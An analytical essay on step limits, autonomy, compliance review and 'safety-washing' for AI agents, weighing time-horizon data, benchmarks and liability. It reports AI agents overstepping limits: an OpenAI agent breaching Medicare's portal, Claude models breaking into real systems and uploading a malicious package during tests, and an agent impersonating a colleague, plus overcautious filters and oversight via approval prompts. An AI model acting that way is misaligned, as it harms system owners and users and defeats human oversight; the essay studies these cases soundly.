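In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Whatever boundary should have kept the agent out of other people's systems failed. Information Age reported in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

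Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment, which should have been isolated, to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

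A cap on the number of steps would have been a poor defence in all three cases. It might have interrupted the deletion of Yue's inbox, but a single command can delete thousands of messages. The accidents had mostly to do with what the agents could access. In the cases of Yue and Anthropic, people believed that a limit was in place when it wasn't. This supports the defenders' view that agents need limits, particularly ones that are enforced and tested. A signed review that accepted the instruction or the isolation without testing it would have missed the problem.

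Three accidents show that capable models still exceed their limits, but they can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### The objection that caps are out of date

Critics object that companies set many of these caps for much weaker models. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. A ten-step limit may have suited those models but may be needlessly strict now.

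The usual evidence for this objection is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts how likely a model is to complete a task that takes people a given time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. About a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had set a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but the progress is still large.

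METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can safely work alone for 27 hours.

The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. Opus 4.5's was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Extending a curve through those two points to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That estimate is unreliable because the curve rests on few tasks and the 99% point lies far outside the data, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to very reliable work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them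 very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does expect horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much the company loses when it fails. Suppose the company gains *v* from a success and loses *L* from a failure. Letting the agent work alone is worthwhile if its success rate *p* satisfies *p* × *v* > (1 − *p*) × *L*. At a 50% success rate, the loss from a failure must be smaller than the gain from a success. This is often true when the agent writes a program that a team tests before using, because a failed attempt wastes only some computation and a little of somebody's time. If the loss is 100 times the gain, as it might be for a payment to the wrong account, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time.

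Unlike most work, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful.

Records from real work show shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Seven months earlier, the rates were 23% and 13%. They also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the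 research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support a gap, but they also show success rates at least doubling in seven months, so an old cap on how long agents may work alone still looks out of date.

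The critics are probably right about many step limits. A ten-step cap on a coding agent that works in a sandbox and runs its own tests probably makes the agent much less useful and prevents little harm. But a longer time horizon doesn't justify removing every limit, because it provides little information about rare, serious failures.

Counting steps is also a crude way to limit risk. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get the location of some code from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. If the limit had applied to outside changes instead, a person would have had to review those two actions first, and the agent could have done the rest alone.

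### Widening autonomy as the record grows

Many defenders of limits propose that a company give an agent little autonomy at first and more as its record justifies. An adviser writing on Mondaq suggests that a company begin with agents for personal productivity, move on to internal back-office work, then to narrow sales and service agents that pass problems to a person, and only then consider agents that make payments or important commercial decisions. The adviser thinks people can't follow the actions of this last group quickly enough, so other software would have to monitor the agents and alert people.

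The proposal works only if the agent's record is long enough to show that failures are rare. If an agent completes 300 tasks in a row without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would complete 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. A large airline's agent might handle 300 cancellations in a day, but an agent that closes a company's books once a month would need 25 years to complete 300 tasks.

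The tasks in the record must also resemble the ones the agent will do alone. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Relying on the average would therefore give the agent too much autonomy on some tasks and too little on others. A company could let the agent cancel simple tickets alone but still require approval for bookings with several passengers.

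People approve many dangerous actions, so a company can't judge an agent by its record of approvals alone. It has to check a sample of the agent's actions carefully, including approved ones. It should score what the agent proposed before a person corrected it, since nobody will correct the agent once it works alone.

A rule set in advance could also make reviewers less afraid of being blamed for lifting a limit. If the company has already decided that 3,000 carefully checked cancellations with no serious error are enough, nobody has to take that risk alone. The same rule can also require approval again after a serious error.

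When a company replaces an agent's model, the agent's past record mostly stops applying, because the new model may fail on different cases. Chatrath and colleagues would have the company rerun its stored test cases on the changed agent, which could take days, while building a new record in live use might take months. If the new model passes, the company can keep the wider permissions, though it would be sensible to check more of the model's actions for the first few weeks.

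## The charge that compliance review is safety-washing

Two of the accidents in 2026 involved limits that people trusted but that had no effect. Summer Yue had told an agent to ask before acting, and Anthropic's testers thought their test environment was cut off from the internet. Critics of compliance review suspect that many company limits are also ineffective, and that companies keep them because they give the appearance of safety.

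### Where the word comes from

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 after seeing hotels ask guests to reuse their towels to save the environment. The hotels also saved on laundry, and Westerveld concluded that profit was often the real aim. The later term "ethics-washing" follows the same pattern. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that some critics use it for technology companies that publish AI principles and hire ethics staff without much effect on their products or business decisions.

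Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in 2022 to describe people misleadingly presenting themselves or their projects as better for AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) than they are. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train a model to use every API in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but acknowledged that this might be wrong. A reader replied that people in AI ethics had already used the word in 2018.

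A second writer independently had the same idea and applied it to companies in general. A company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it, or set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. The writer listed weaker incentives as one of the problems, since a company that can get a reputation for safety cheaply has less reason to pay for actual safety work.

One objection to the term "safety-washing" is that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to making advanced AI safe, so the term could become an insult for anyone who prefers a different approach. This is a good objection about future AI systems. It is weaker for an agent that changes flight bookings, because researchers can count the forbidden cancellations it makes with and without a control.

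### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term, in a way researchers can test, as presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. A company could, for example, train a larger model, see its score on a "safety" benchmark rise, and announce that it had made AI safer.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, they worked in three steps.

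1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as maths and medical questions, and put all the scores on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of those benchmarks on which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's ability score.
3. They compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

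Scores on pairs of ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlates with ability about as strongly is hard to tell apart from another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
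| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

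Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked ability. On the last three in the table, more capable models tended to do worse.

The choice of metric can cause this problem by itself. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (lower is better), includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so the first model scores 0.0475 and the second 0.24. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure without that term.

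A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability, because a more capable model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people. But the developer can't present the improvement as the result of safety work. Ren and colleagues blame the confusion on people assuming that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies wanting good publicity, and researchers wanting grants.

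Later work mostly supports their worry. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only predefined risks and 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates.

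Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran similar checks on tests of agent safety. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, where models label recorded agent runs as safe or unsafe, it labelled only 4% of the harmless runs as safe. A weak agent may look safe on AgentHarm partly because it can't finish the harmful task.

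Wang and colleagues also checked whether safer models were worse at ordinary work. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found no clear link between any of the three safety scores and success on τ²-Bench's retail tasks. With about 20 models, they could have detected only a strong link, so a moderate loss of usefulness remains possible.

### From public claims to internal review

All of this concerns what companies and researchers tell the public. No prominent author seems to have applied "safety-washing" to the internal review that decides what a company's agents may do, so using it that way extends the term's meaning.

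Less prominent critics do make the complaint in other words. *AI Safety Is Not a Checkbox* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes dozens of safety reviews in which somebody listed the risks, somebody else signed, and nobody read the document again until an auditor asked for it. The post calls this "compliance theater". It contrasts these reviews with an output filter that stopped a faulty customer summary within 340 milliseconds.

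The argument against review has four steps.

1. Review produces documents, sign-offs and restrictions.
2. Reviewers favour the ones that lower what the company may have to pay, because that is what they answer for.
3. Some of these do little or nothing for customers or anyone else outside the company.
4. The company describes them all as safety.

A restriction meant to avoid lawsuits becomes safety-washing when the company tells customers that it is there to keep them safe. If a lawyer stops an agent from discussing refunds and says that the aim is to avoid lawsuits, the restriction may be wasteful, but the lawyer has misled nobody.

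### Older evidence of compliance for show

Researchers noticed the same pattern long before companies had AI agents. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws didn't spell out how to comply, so companies created policies and offices that showed they were trying, and courts came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment. Researchers call this symbolic compliance.

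*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) makes the same argument about privacy, based on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and software vendors, among other sources. It argues that trainings, audits and paper trails often stand in for real protection. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of Waldman's later work, judges may first mention a company's privacy procedures, then treat them as relevant, and finally accept them as compliance. Waldman told the privacy blog TeachPrivacy that privacy staff do care, but work within corporate structures that co-opt them.

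Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) adds a reason why checking may not expose the problem. Auditors often spend more time examining whether an organisation has a system of control than examining the work itself. An auditor of the airline's agent might confirm that an employee approves every refund without asking whether that employee has ever rejected one.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An employee who clicks "approve" on a hundred agent actions a day is in that position. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands, so a company that relies on such approvals gets someone to blame but little protection against harmful actions.

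Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a community post on a European Commission website, goes further and describes a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings per shift as a "human-as-shield". The post claims that no human review can catch confident AI errors. Its evidence is a leading law firm that filed briefs with invented citations. One firm's failure can't prove that claim, and participants in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

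Ahlawat and colleagues provide more direct evidence about technology companies from interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics or had done so within the previous three years. Half of them described taking guidance from legal and policy staff and setting priorities by regulatory risk. Some said this had pushed out other work, such as explaining a system's decisions to its users. One participant said the team's work now served the business and its legal obligations rather than the products' users. Another described a company-wide blocklist, put in place before public demonstrations of new products, that broke other systems.

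The interviewees have a professional interest in ethics teams having more power, and few of the examples involve agents. But the interviews support the second and third steps of the argument, because legal risk determined which problems got attention and some hurried restrictions didn't address the underlying fault.

### Why a selfish control can still protect people

The same interviews also contain the best evidence for the defence. Regulation was ethics staff's most effective argument. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and similarly found that staff often use regulatory risk to persuade their companies to invest in this work. Some real protections would never have reached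 the product without the fear of liability.

Whether limiting liability also limits harm depends on how the law assigns liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The two rules give a company different reasons to invest in safety.

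Suppose, with invented numbers, that the airline's agent has a 2% chance each year of an incident that costs passengers $2 million. The airline has to pay only if a court finds it careless, which happens half the time.

| Airline's choice | Passengers' expected loss | Airline's expected bill if liable only when careless | Airline's expected bill if always liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
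| Fix the agent, so incidents are half as likely | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Add paperwork, so a finding of carelessness is half as likely | $40,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

If the airline is liable only when it is careless, the fix and the paperwork save it the same amount, so it will choose whichever is cheaper. If it is always liable, only the fix saves money. The tribunal in the Air Canada case asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, which is closer to the first rule. But the table exaggerates the gap, because courts often find records of real tests more persuasive than a file of signatures, and running the tests may reveal faults. If companies were always liable, they might withdraw agents that do more good than harm.

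A company's mixed motives don't show whether a particular control works. Scholl makes this point with hotel towel signs, guessing that their net effect on the environment is mildly positive even though hotels would probably care less about water if it cost less. Similarly, the airline's rule against cancelling a stranger's ticket spares the airline a complaint and lets the stranger keep a seat. Knowing the motive does help to predict what a company will neglect, which is mostly protection that benefits only outsiders. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that fairness work with no near-term legal risk and a strong negative effect on the product had virtually no chance.

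Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company's review works either. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the 161 also covered older kinds of AI. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft runs such reviews, but the shortage of experiments is in the studies they reviewed. Critics who call a company's review safety-washing are usually guessing, and so are companies that call their own reviews effective.

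Paperwork can at least give outsiders something to check. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that several American states now require companies to produce transparency reports, summaries of training data and accounts of incidents. Investors, customers and regulators can compare these with the company's public claims and sue over the differences. The three lawyers advise companies on such risks, so they have a reason to emphasise them. If they are right, a company that exaggerates its safety faces a new legal risk, though it could respond by claiming less.

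A complete compliance file doesn't show that an agent is safe. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that a company can meet compliance requirements on paper while its governance is weak, and can document its governance while its agent behaves unsafely.

### Four tests for any control

Because motives are hard to see, it is more useful to ask about the control itself.

- Does it name a harm, and the person who would suffer it?
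- Has anyone measured its effect?
- Has anyone counted what it costs the people who use the agent?
- Would the company keep it if nobody outside could see it?

Measuring a control's effect takes more than reporting how often it triggers. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate speech. Hate speech requests were almost three times as common in real conversations, so about 69 of them per million queries would get through, compared with 11 about self-harm. Which group does more harm also depends on how serious the requests are, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm.

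A useless control can look good if an evaluation ignores the burden on users. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe runs a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A review that records every danger it prevented but none of the legitimate work it stopped has the same flaw, because a ban on everything would look excellent.

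The table applies the four tests to a coded rule that rejects a cancellation unless the ticket belongs to the customer and to a permission prompt that appears before each command a coding agent tries to run.

| Test | Coded rule on ticket ownership | Routine permission prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names a harm? | Yes. A stranger would lose a seat. | No. The question is the same for harmless and destructive commands. |
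| Effect measured? | Yes, together with other rules. Runs that broke the airline's checkable rules fell from 20% to zero with GPT-5. | Yes, and it is small. Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. |
| Cost to users counted? | Partly. Task success was 68% without the rules and 70% with them, on 50 simulated tasks. | Partly. Each prompt takes about eight seconds, but nobody has properly measured the work lost while the agent waits. |
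| Kept if unseen? | Probably. Wrong cancellations cost the airline money and customers. | Doubtful. Much of its value to the company is the record that an employee agreed. |

The coded rule does well, but the airline should still count how many rightful owners it turns away. The routine prompt does badly, mostly because it doesn't name a harm. A prompt would do much better if it appeared only before an irreversible payment and explained the payment's combined effect. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, this fuller prompt more than halved the share of malicious requests that people approved.

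The fourth test is the hardest to apply, since it depends on a situation that outsiders can't observe. Reasonable clues are how a company treats agents that only its own staff use and what it does when it finds a better safeguard. Anthropic, for instance, stopped making approval prompts the default for many customers once it had a guard model that caught more. But passing this test doesn't prove goodwill. A hotel, for example, would keep its towel signs even if no environmentalist ever visited, because they reduce its laundry bill.

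### The complaint that companies restrict too little

Other critics worry that companies restrict too little, especially when developing their most powerful models. For the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the top grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

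The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause if their models approached certain levels of danger. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's rules allow changes if competitors behave differently, and its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. From 2024 to 2026, the same four companies also reversed their bans on military use.

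The argument for a conditional pledge is that a careful company that paused alone would hand the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stop on the same verifiable terms. The reviewers reply that if every company waits for the others, all their standards will fall. Both arguments have some force, but a pledge that depends on what competitors do protects the public less than the original pledge did, and companies had already taken credit for the original.

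In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index's method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. This is true of customers who want such controls, but anyone else can download the same model and leave them out.

Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have graded more generously. A bigger limitation is that the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and assumes that official reports are truthful. A company can therefore earn a better grade by publishing a good framework, the kind of document that critics of safety-washing distrust. The institute also graded benchmark results and real incidents, which lowered some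 companies' grades.

Its reviewers use "safety-washing" in the word's original sense, criticising companies for presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

A company can restrict too much and too little at the same time. Anthropic admitted that the filters on Claude Fable 5 were stricter than ideal, yet filters on customers' requests did nothing to stop its own models from breaking into outside systems during tests. Anthropic published the incidents itself, which is the opposite of safety-washing, but a customer who judged its safety by how often Claude refused would have missed this problem.

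Companies that buy agents face the same problem on a smaller scale. An airline might forbid its agent to discuss refunds while its booking system still accepts every cancellation the agent sends. The rule denies customers useful answers without protecting other passengers from having their bookings wrongly cancelled. This can easily happen when lawyers review what the agent says but nobody tests what its tools let it do.

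Models often don't fill these gaps. Raconteur's *AI agents consistently violate EU law* reports tests by Aithos that put agents in virtual workplaces and checked whether they complied with EU law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in 54% of cases, GPT 5.5 in 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10%. None of the models refused the two tasks that involved exploiting elderly people or inferring workers' emotions, which the EU classes as unacceptable risks. These are tests of models, and a company's own rules could still block such tasks if the company thought of them. But a review focused mostly on what the company might have to pay for could easily miss them.
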